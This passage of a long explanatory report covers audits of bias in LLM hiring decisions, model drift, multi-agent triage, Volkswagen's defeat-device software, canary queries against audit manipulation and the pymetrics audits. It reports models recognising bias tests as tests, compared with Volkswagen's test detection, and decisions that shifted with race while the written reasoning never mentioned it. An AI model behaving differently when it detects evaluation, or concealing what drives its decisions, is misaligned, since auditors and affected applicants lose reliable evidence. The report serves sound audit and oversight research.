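| 15% of pairs get different decisions | 2,930 pairs | 11,750 pairs |
| 10% of pairs get different decisions | 1,950 pairs | 7,830 pairs |
| 5% of pairs get different decisions | 970 pairs | 3,910 pairs |

The share of differing pairs depends on the model. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, it ranged from 2.3% for one of Google's Gemma models to 15.2% for a small Llama model from Meta. A tester who assumes 10% could therefore use far more pairs than necessary or too few.

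The oldest model in that study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which assumes that when only one applicant in a pair is accepted, it is equally likely to be either one. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443), or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

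A result can look more certain than it is for two reasons. First, four pairs that share a job posting are not independent evidence, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. This changed none of their main conclusions. Second, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about half the time. Two of the reported gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

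### Why hiring audits disagree

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model they tested that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias, but they did not test that explanation, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. They also say GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap is larger than that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' published figure for employers is 2.1, almost the same as the model's.

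*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks (2025), reports much larger gaps. They gave models real CVs with altered names and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's gap, for example, went from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. The same models read the same CVs in both conditions, so the added context must have caused the change.

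The effect was hard to predict. When the prompt included text from Meta's careers page and the models answered only yes or no, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of applicants. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

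Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

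A result like that is informative only if the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in some of the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also used only 12 basic profiles in each field. A name is most likely to change the decision when an applicant is borderline, and a set that small may contain few borderline applicants.

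Prompt context probably explains part of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with simple prompts either. Gao and colleagues used real job postings, with the company's name and location, and found intermediate gaps. But the studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A bare prompt can also look like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests from their study and asked what the purpose had been. When the request contained one application under four names, 89% of the open-ended answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models had also ranked all four candidates equal every time, so those requests revealed no preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of candidates with different qualifications, which the models almost never described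 as a test unless the question suggested it.

Results also depend on the kind of answer a tester asks for. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions that combined two genders with six ethnic groups. On average, every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model could invite women to interview more often and still estimate lower pay for them. But the CVs also described men and women differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers kept these descriptions identical and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Where those changes had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

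A name can suggest class as well as race, and how much it does so varies between models. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one model associated 93% of the Black-sounding names with lower social status, while a Qwen model did so for none. The rate among human raters was 56%. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also tended to favour popular names and names associated with older people. Two audits that use different lists of "Black names" may therefore test different mixtures of race, class and familiarity. Other cues do not avoid the problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that several kinds of cue for the same group were not interchangeable.

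Human recruiters may be less sensitive to such details. Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in how employers responded to first names of the same race and sex, which suggests that race was the main signal. No equivalent result supports the same conclusion for language models in general.

### When an audit result expires

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether a result remains valid that long when the model belongs to an outside provider. The study used investment decisions instead of hiring decisions. Each model read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros.

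The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied. Facchini paired 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins, with six universities to make 216 founders. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented an elite education, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology an ordinary one. In every run, Facchini sent 25 requests about each founder, or 5,400 requests per run. The rounds took place on September 14, 2025, on the same date in 2026 and again five weeks later. The last round used six pitches instead of one. The total was 248,400 requests over 13 months.

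By September 2026, the providers had shut down two of the four models in the first round, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 identifier, a dated name that is supposed to refer to one fixed version.

GPT-4.1 gave different answers to identical prompts in 2025 and 2026. On average, it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Founders with French names had an advantage over those with white American names in 2025 but not in 2026. The penalty for having attended a Chinese university instead of an American one shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having attended a British one shrank by 79%. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). Five weeks later, the advantage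 for elite universities was almost unchanged.

The evidence for any single change is weaker. Several changes were significant when Facchini treated every request as independent, but none were after correction when the analysis accounted for there being only 36 names. Facchini also could not determine the cause. OpenAI states in its documentation that infrastructure changes can alter the same model's output a few times a year, but no document records such a change in this period. The 2025 replies were stored without a record of which model produced them.

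Ordinary variation between runs is another possible explanation. The elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, though the model's identifier stayed the same. That change is larger than GPT-4.1's fall from 0.47 to 0.37 over a year. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, which is not enough to show how much results vary when the provider changes nothing.

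The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round. Facchini doesn't claim that this advantage is unfair, only that it is large enough to track. But its form could change when a new model replaced an old one. Between DeepSeek's 2025 model and its successor, the elite advantage in the amount given to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33.

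Providers control the timing of such changes. Facchini examined documents and contracts from six companies and found that notice periods for retiring models ranged from none to six months. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, Mistral and OpenAI had each promised six months and given three. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but the model's replies did not show it.

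Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model, and recording the version that produced each reply. Version records would show when a model had been replaced, but might not show every change in behaviour, since Claude's results changed while its reported version stayed the same.

### Teams of models

Some systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before a final decision. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested such systems on emergency-room triage. They used 120 real cases in which they changed only the patient's stated race, and a similar set in which they changed only the sex. Five copies of a model answered separately, read some of one another's answers over two rounds and passed their conclusions to a final step that made the decision. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements for which copies could read one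 another's answers.

Models working alone gave the Black and white versions of a patient different urgency levels in 6% to 11% of comparisons, usually rating the Black patient as more urgent. The direction was the same in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. The average gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale, but a model's gap when it worked alone did not predict its gap in a team. When each copy could read only the one before it, Qwen3's gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064, while Mistral's shrank from 0.086 to 0.053. The individual figures are uncertain because they come from three runs per combination.

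Discussion also produced a bias that tests of single models had missed. In teams that communicated through a central copy, the models ordered scans more often for men than for women during the first round. The gap had disappeared by the final decision, so it did not affect the care the team assigned, and a test of the team's decisions would not have detected it either.

Removing every mention of race before the final step barely changed the racial gap, because the gap was already present in the copies' urgency scores. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running the whole system once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions. The same procedure would work for a team of models that screens job applicants, though the researchers did not test one.

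### What invented applicants leave out

A model that passes a paired test can still disadvantage one group because of differences in experience or education, which appear only in records of real applicants. At Barcelona's public employment agency, women were about half of the people registered and about half of those hired, but *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

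The hiring audits described here also used researchers' own prompts rather than an employer's system. An employer or its software supplier chooses the job criteria, the instructions, the cut-off score and whether the model rates candidates one at a time or compares them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, argue that the whole configured system needs testing, not just the model inside it. They found little or no bias from names in four models, but when a model had to choose between two CVs, their order significantly affected its choice. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Testing a general-purpose model cannot establish whether Workday's tools discriminated against those applicants.

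Recruiters may also follow, ignore or correct a model's advice. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. Since human reviewers are also biased, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* leaves open whether models will add to those biases or reduce them. Sending invented applicants to real employers, as Kline and colleagues did, measures the combined effect of software and staff but can't separate the two. It also misses any bias that appears only after the first contact.

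## Volkswagen's diesel software: laboratory tests against road measurements

A test is only informative if the system behaves as it does in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models can sometimes recognise a test of bias. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to recognise an official emissions test. When the software detected test conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx) than the law allowed. These gases contribute to smog and fine particles, which can worsen asthma.

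### A probe with public inputs

Before a car model can go on sale in the United States, it must pass a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. It follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American pattern, FTP-75, takes about 31 minutes and simulates 17.8 km of city driving with frequent stops.

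The laboratory test is a black-box probe, in which the regulator sets the speeds and temperature and measures tailpipe emissions without examining the engine-control software. The inputs are the same every time, and anyone can look them up. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *How They Did It* that publishing the procedure lets an independent party repeat the test fairly, but also lets a manufacturer make a car behave differently during the test.

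The alternative is to drive the car on ordinary roads with a portable emissions measurement system on board. This is closer to observing a system in use, because traffic, hills and weather determine much of the engine's work. The researchers still pick the cars and the routes, so it isn't pure in-the-wild testing. US regulators required on-road checks for heavy-duty engines but not for passenger cars.

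### Three cars on West Coast roads

Researchers at the European Commission had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how European-designed diesels performed in America. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

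*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the cars. Cars A and B had the same 2-litre engine. Car A captured NOx in a trap, which the engine had to clear regularly by burning extra fuel, while Car B broke it down by injecting urea into the exhaust. Car C was heavier and had a 3-litre engine and a urea system. The team rented two of the cars, got the third from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes and found none.

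In 2013, the team drove the cars on up to five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, also tested Cars A and B in its laboratory. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, and the table shows each car's average as a multiple of that limit.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (FTP-75) | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
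| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues reported that emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit for Car A and 5 to 20 times the limit for Car B. They also drove Car B almost 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged about six times the limit. The car met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

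The instruments did not explain the gap between the laboratory and road results. When the team ran its portable equipment alongside CARB's in the laboratory, the two gave similar results for Car B, 0.015 and 0.018 grams per kilometre. Cold engines did not explain the gap either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. The city route in Los Angeles followed, with minor changes, the streets on which the original laboratory cycle was based, yet Car B emitted about 50 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory.

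Still, the road tests differed from the laboratory test in several ways at once. Equipment and passengers made the cars about 10% heavier than the laboratory settings allowed for, and the routes had steeper hills. Car C came close to the limit on most routes but exceeded it almost tenfold in the hills, which suggests that hard driving alone can greatly raise emissions.

Thompson and colleagues could not determine why Car B emitted so much more than Car C, which used similar technology. They suggested that Car B might have a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst, an undersized catalyst, or an injection strategy that saved urea so that drivers could refill less often. Car A's NOx emissions rose while it was burning soot out of its particle filter, but this could explain only a small part of the excess, since the car still emitted about 32 times the limit in the hills on a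 run without filter cleaning.

The researchers also treated the laboratory result as "further confirmation" that Cars A and B had no malfunctions and were operating as intended. This would have been a reasonable inference if the manufacturer had been honest. But a car that detects the test will pass it whatever it does on the road, so the pass was no evidence of its road emissions. The study established a large discrepancy in two cars and explicitly limited its conclusions to the cars tested.

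### The admission

The university later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated further and demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. On September 3, 2015, the company admitted to both agencies that its 2-litre diesels contained a defeat device.

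The law defines a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine or preventing an accident. High emissions on the road are therefore not enough to prove a violation. Volkswagen admitted that the cause was software that changed the car's behaviour when it detected a test. On September 18 the EPA formally accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars sold in the US since 2008, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

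The admission did not cover Volkswagen's 3-litre engines, so CARB tested those too. In a letter of November 2, CARB (2015) told the company that it had added screening tests to the standard cycles. The results pointed to defeat devices in Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models. Audi officials then admitted to three undisclosed emission control devices, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan* (2015). Regulators could thus find such software with black-box tests once they went beyond the standard cycles.

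### What the firmware added

A company's admission covers only what it chooses to acknowledge. Contag and colleagues looked for independent evidence in the firmware, the software built into the engine's control unit. They also used technical documents describing what each part of the software does, which car enthusiasts who modify their engines had been sharing online. The researchers could not be completely sure the documents were authentic, but found no sign that anyone had altered them.

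The researchers first worked out by hand how the software recognised test conditions and what it changed in response. They then wrote a program to search for the same mechanism in other firmware versions. The program successfully analysed 924 of 963 versions, averaging less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. At least one of the settings for recognising a test was active in 333 of these. In the other 73, every such setting was switched off, so finding the code in a car does not show that the car used it.

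The researchers also traced the mechanism to the emission controls. In at least 247 versions, it changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas through the engine, a process that reduces NOx. This is strong evidence of design, because the code changed the emission controls when it recognised a test. The versions spanned eight years, and some from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating, recognised tests more precisely than earlier ones.

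Bosch, a German supplier, made the control units and wrote their software, which carmakers adjusted by setting values for each model. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence in the firmware that Bosch had created the defeat device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. They also found a different defeat device in a Fiat that used the same type of control unit. The code does not show which managers or engineers at Bosch or Volkswagen approved the first device, or what they knew.

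Their program would not have found the Fiat device by itself, because it searched only for mechanisms that worked like Volkswagen's. A clean result from such a search rules out only one known design. Firmware analysis also can't replace measurement, since the code alone does not show how much NOx a car emits.

### Emissions testing after 2015

On September 25, 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its compliance programmes, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. CARB also told carmakers that it would use enhanced procedures for diesel cars.

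By 2014, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval process, according to a report by the ICCT (2014). New car models in the European Union have had to pass such a test since September 2017.

Road tests after the scandal found high emissions in cars from many manufacturers. The British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. On average they emitted more than six times the limit. The manufacturers did not deny using software that reduced emission controls on the road, but argued that it was legally exempt. A road test can show that the controls were reduced, but whether an exemption applies depends on why the software reduced them.

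The ICCT later published a seven-step method for detecting suspicious changes in a car's emission controls from measurements alone, without reading its code. It demonstrated the method on two Mercedes-Benz cars.

### Comparing audit answers with ordinary ones

The road study compared a system's behaviour under test with its behaviour in use. An assessor can make the same comparison for software that makes decisions about people, and has reason to. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams than a wider search would have revealed.

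A company may be able to pass an audit by changing only a few of its model's answers. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and fails the model if the selection rates differ by more than a set tolerance. Each changed answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. If the difference exceeds the tolerance by one point, the lender can pass by changing two answers.

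To catch this, the auditor can include check queries, also called canaries, for which it already knows the system's ordinary answer. One way to get those answers is to send the same applications beforehand through the service that customers use. Any difference between the two answers suggests manipulation. If the company alters m of the n answers in the audit, and the auditor has k check queries, Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

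P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the company cannot tell a check query from the rest of the audit. If it can tell, it will not alter that answer, and the check will not expose the manipulation. A single check therefore exposes the manipulation with probability qm/n, and all k checks miss it with probability (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 100 checks, two altered answers out of 400 and q = 1, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. If the company recognises half the checks, so that q = 0.5, the probability falls to 22%. The table assumes q = 1.

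| Answers altered, of 400 | Gap hidden | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 8 | 4 points | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 20 | 10 points | 40% | 92% | 99% |

The formula treats each check as an independent draw. If the 100 checks are all different queries from the same 400, the chance of catching at least one of two altered answers is a little higher, about 44%. Checking all 400 would catch every change, but an auditor with that many ordinary answers could calculate the selection rates directly from them and would not need the audit. Check queries are most useful when ordinary answers are expensive or hard to get.

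Volkswagen's deception was easier to expose in one respect, because its software changed the car's behaviour for the whole test rather than for two moments in 400. A few trips were enough to reveal the gap between laboratory and road emissions. But driving conditions never match the laboratory exactly, so only a large gap was convincing. Testers can give software exactly the same input twice, so even one changed answer is suspicious. It isn't proof, though, since some models answer partly at random, and Facchini found that a model's answers can change over time while its name stays the same.

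Godinot and colleagues propose making manipulation harder by hiding which answers the auditor will use. The company first answers many more queries than the auditor needs and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random selection through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor has read. To be confident of passing, the company has to alter answers across the whole set.

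Calculations for several datasets assumed that a company wanted to hide half of the difference between groups. For a model trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data, hiding half of the racial gap took 39 altered answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new method. With 50 checks, the probability of detection rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech model in which one language group made up only 8% of the data, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, because changing a few answers for a small group shifts that group's rate a lot.

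With this method, the company doesn't know which answers count, but it still knows that the whole set of queries is for an audit. It could use a fairer model for every query in the set and a different one for its customers, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently throughout the laboratory test than on the road. To detect this, auditors would still need answers from ordinary use to check against.

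## pymetrics: a hiring system seen through its code, its summaries and its decisions

Auditors need records of a system's ordinary decisions to know whether it behaves the same way outside the audit, but companies rarely share them. pymetrics, a hiring-software company founded in 2013, shared its records. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reported on an audit of the company's source code, which contained the fairness check that pymetrics had promised. The company's own researchers published summary statistics that showed no large gap between racial groups. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed four years of the system's real recommendations and found large gaps in many individual jobs.

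### How pymetrics screened applicants

Employers sent their applicants to pymetrics' website or app to play 12 or 16 short games, most of which came from psychological studies. The software recorded how people played, not whether they won, to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. The code that Wilson and colleagues audited turned each person's play into 64 numbers.

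To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked the employer's successful staff in that role, usually 50 to 100 people, to play the same games as applicants. It drew a comparison group from its database of earlier players, and a statistical program learned what distinguished the two groups. An applicant who played like the successful staff got a high score and a recommendation. About 42% of applications got no recommendation. Employers made the final choice, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat a missing recommendation as a rejection that no human is likely to review.

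This design can reproduce an existing imbalance. If an employer's successful staff come mainly from one group, and people in that group tend to play the games differently, the model may favour them even without information about race or sex. pymetrics therefore tested each model before release on a separate set of earlier players, typically more than 10,000 people who had stated their race and sex. Every group had to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The company searched for a combination of features that met this standard and still predicted well, and released no model if it found none.

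### The source-code audit

A team from Northeastern University carried out the audit in the summer of 2020, and pymetrics paid for it. The team asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, and they use no obvious substitute such as a postcode |
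| Can a client's biased data get an unfair model past the check? | The team tried and failed |
| Can a careless or malicious employee release an unfair model? | The software allows it, but a manual review makes it unlikely |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data undermine the check? | It affects groups differently, but not enough to change the result |

For the third question, the auditors imagined an employer that wanted pymetrics to approve a biased model. Such a client might supply data from staff of a single race, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. When the auditors manipulated the staff data themselves, the code either failed to produce a model that passed or found one that was fair despite the data, so no biased model was approved.

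The answer to the fourth question depended on employees following procedure, because nothing in the code stopped a data scientist from uploading a model without running the check, and the company's servers did not repeat the test. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection, since two employees would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

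The fifth question concerned players who skipped part of a game. pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that both the pattern of gaps and the way people played differed between racial groups, so the median might suit some groups better than others. They retested one model with several other ways of filling the gaps. It still passed, even when they assumed that an employer would accept only the top 20% of applicants.

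An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. To limit it, pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw any results. The audit team did not tell the company which tests it planned. It published the contract and the budget, and it kept the right to publish unfavourable findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem.

The company still had some influence. Four of its employees are co-authors of the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. At the company's request, the team's separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), leaves out the section on how pymetrics trains its models. pymetrics also supplied the files, which covered seven completed projects, and said it had picked five of them at random. The auditors assumed good faith,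 and they watched a data scientist build and release a model to confirm that the process matched the code they had read.

The contract also limited what the audit could find. The team agreed not to question the 0.8 standard and not to test groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. It did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and it did not audit the tests that pymetrics said it repeated every year on models already in use.

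That last exclusion mattered most. The pre-release check used earlier players from many jobs and countries, who may differ from the people applying for a particular job. A model could have an impact ratio of 0.85 among earlier players and 0.70 among real applicants. Wilson and colleagues recognised this problem and thought the yearly tests were a reasonable answer, but their only evidence that the tests took place was the company's own statement.

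### One total for all jobs, or a result for each job

Researchers at pymetrics had published selection rates for real applicants, pooled across all jobs and employers, and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled their own data in the same way. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90.

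A total like this can hide large differences. Suppose a company screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job's ratio is well below 0.8, but the combined figures show perfect equality. A Black applicant for the first job gains nothing from the second job's preference for Black applicants.

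Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose a company accepts 60% of applicants from every group for one job and 20% for another. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, and the rest of each group choose the other job, the company will accept 52 white applicants and 28 Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

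US guidelines apply the 0.8 rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did too. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and chance was an unlikely explanation. To test for chance, they calculated

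z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. A value of 1.96 or more, in either direction, counts as significant. In the first invented job, z is 2.8. With only 30 applicants in each group, the same rates would give 1.5, which is not significant. A small employer can therefore have a large gap that this test cannot distinguish from chance.

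Only 772 positions had enough data on Black applicants, and 136 of them failed both parts of the test. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 82 still failed, or 10.6% of the 772. Fortune (2026) reported that percentage as a share of all jobs in the dataset, but the other 974 positions had too little data to tell how many would have failed.

The 82 positions were popular: they received 39,986 applications from Black applicants (25.9% of the total), and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 47 of 883 positions, which received 14.7% of their applications. White applicants faced it in four.

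The invented jobs above therefore exaggerate how far jobs that favoured Black applicants offset jobs that favoured white ones. In the real case, the gaps mostly ran in one direction, and pymetrics' pooled figures looked acceptable because the total diluted them. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have succeeded if the 82 positions had recommended them at the rate of the most successful group. That shortfall is an average gap of 29 percentage points in those positions, but only about 7.5 points when spread over all applications from Black applicants.

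Grouping positions by occupation hid the adverse impact in individual positions almost as much. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions had an adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with averages below the threshold, and it had very few positions.

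The results were worse for some of the combinations of race and sex that the source-code audit had excluded. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Sex alone made little difference. 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact on women, and one position had an adverse impact on men.

The two studies can both be right, because Wilson and colleagues showed that the company's standard process tested models on earlier players, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to the people who applied. Some models in the data may also predate the audit, or come from a client that had requested a customised process. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics said it withdrew and replaced any model that failed a yearly test. Neither study shows whether pymetrics tested these positions, or what it did about the result.

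### Rejection from every position

When many employers buy screening software from one company, the same person may be rejected by all of them, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% were not recommended for any, but this group had only 522 people, so 4% is about 20 people.

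Some people would fail every time by bad luck alone. If four positions each reject 42% of applicants, and the decisions are independent, a person's chance of failing all four is 0.42⁴, or about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact version of this baseline. For each person, they multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions that the person had actually applied to:

P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

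Here k is the number of positions and each s is one position's selection rate. The researchers averaged the results over everyone who had applied to k positions. The actual rate of systemic rejection was higher than the baseline for every number of applications they examined.

Pymetrics stored each person's results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so someone who played the games badly in January could carry that result into every application until December. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so some people received the same score twice from what appeared to be two separate companies. This was rare, and similar scores probably arose more often because different models gave similar weight to the same traits.

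It is harder to establish how much of the excess comes from having a single supplier, because some applicants may suit fewer jobs than others, and independent employers might all reject them too. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 companies. Rejections of those applications closely matched the baseline. Of the fictitious applicants with ten applications, 3.2% heard from nobody, compared with the 6.4% expected if employers had decided independently. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference.

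The comparison is not very informative because Kline and colleagues assigned qualifications at random, so no invented applicant was consistently weaker than the rest. Real applicants differ in lasting ways, and this alone could push systemic rejection above the baseline, whoever does the screening. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about systemic rejection. The lack of such a measure doesn't affect the gaps between racial groups in the same way, since a regulator can begin investigating adverse impact without one.

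In a further test, the researchers chose 1,000 real applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score each of them with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Changes in the company's systems prevented it from scoring 61 applicants, which left 939 people and almost 465,000 results. Court records could never have allowed such a test of COMPAS. This was a black-box test using real people's data, although the researchers had to trust pymetrics to run it.

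Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 of the 495 models. So by pymetrics' own standards, the people it had rejected every time were suitable for some of the jobs it screened for.

But nobody applies for 495 jobs, many of them in distant cities or unrelated fields. The researchers therefore gave each person a smaller pool of plausible jobs, averaging 145 models. They included a model if it shared at least one real applicant with a model that had already scored the person. With models drawn at random from these pools, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only passed the person on to a recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

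### What the recommendations leave out

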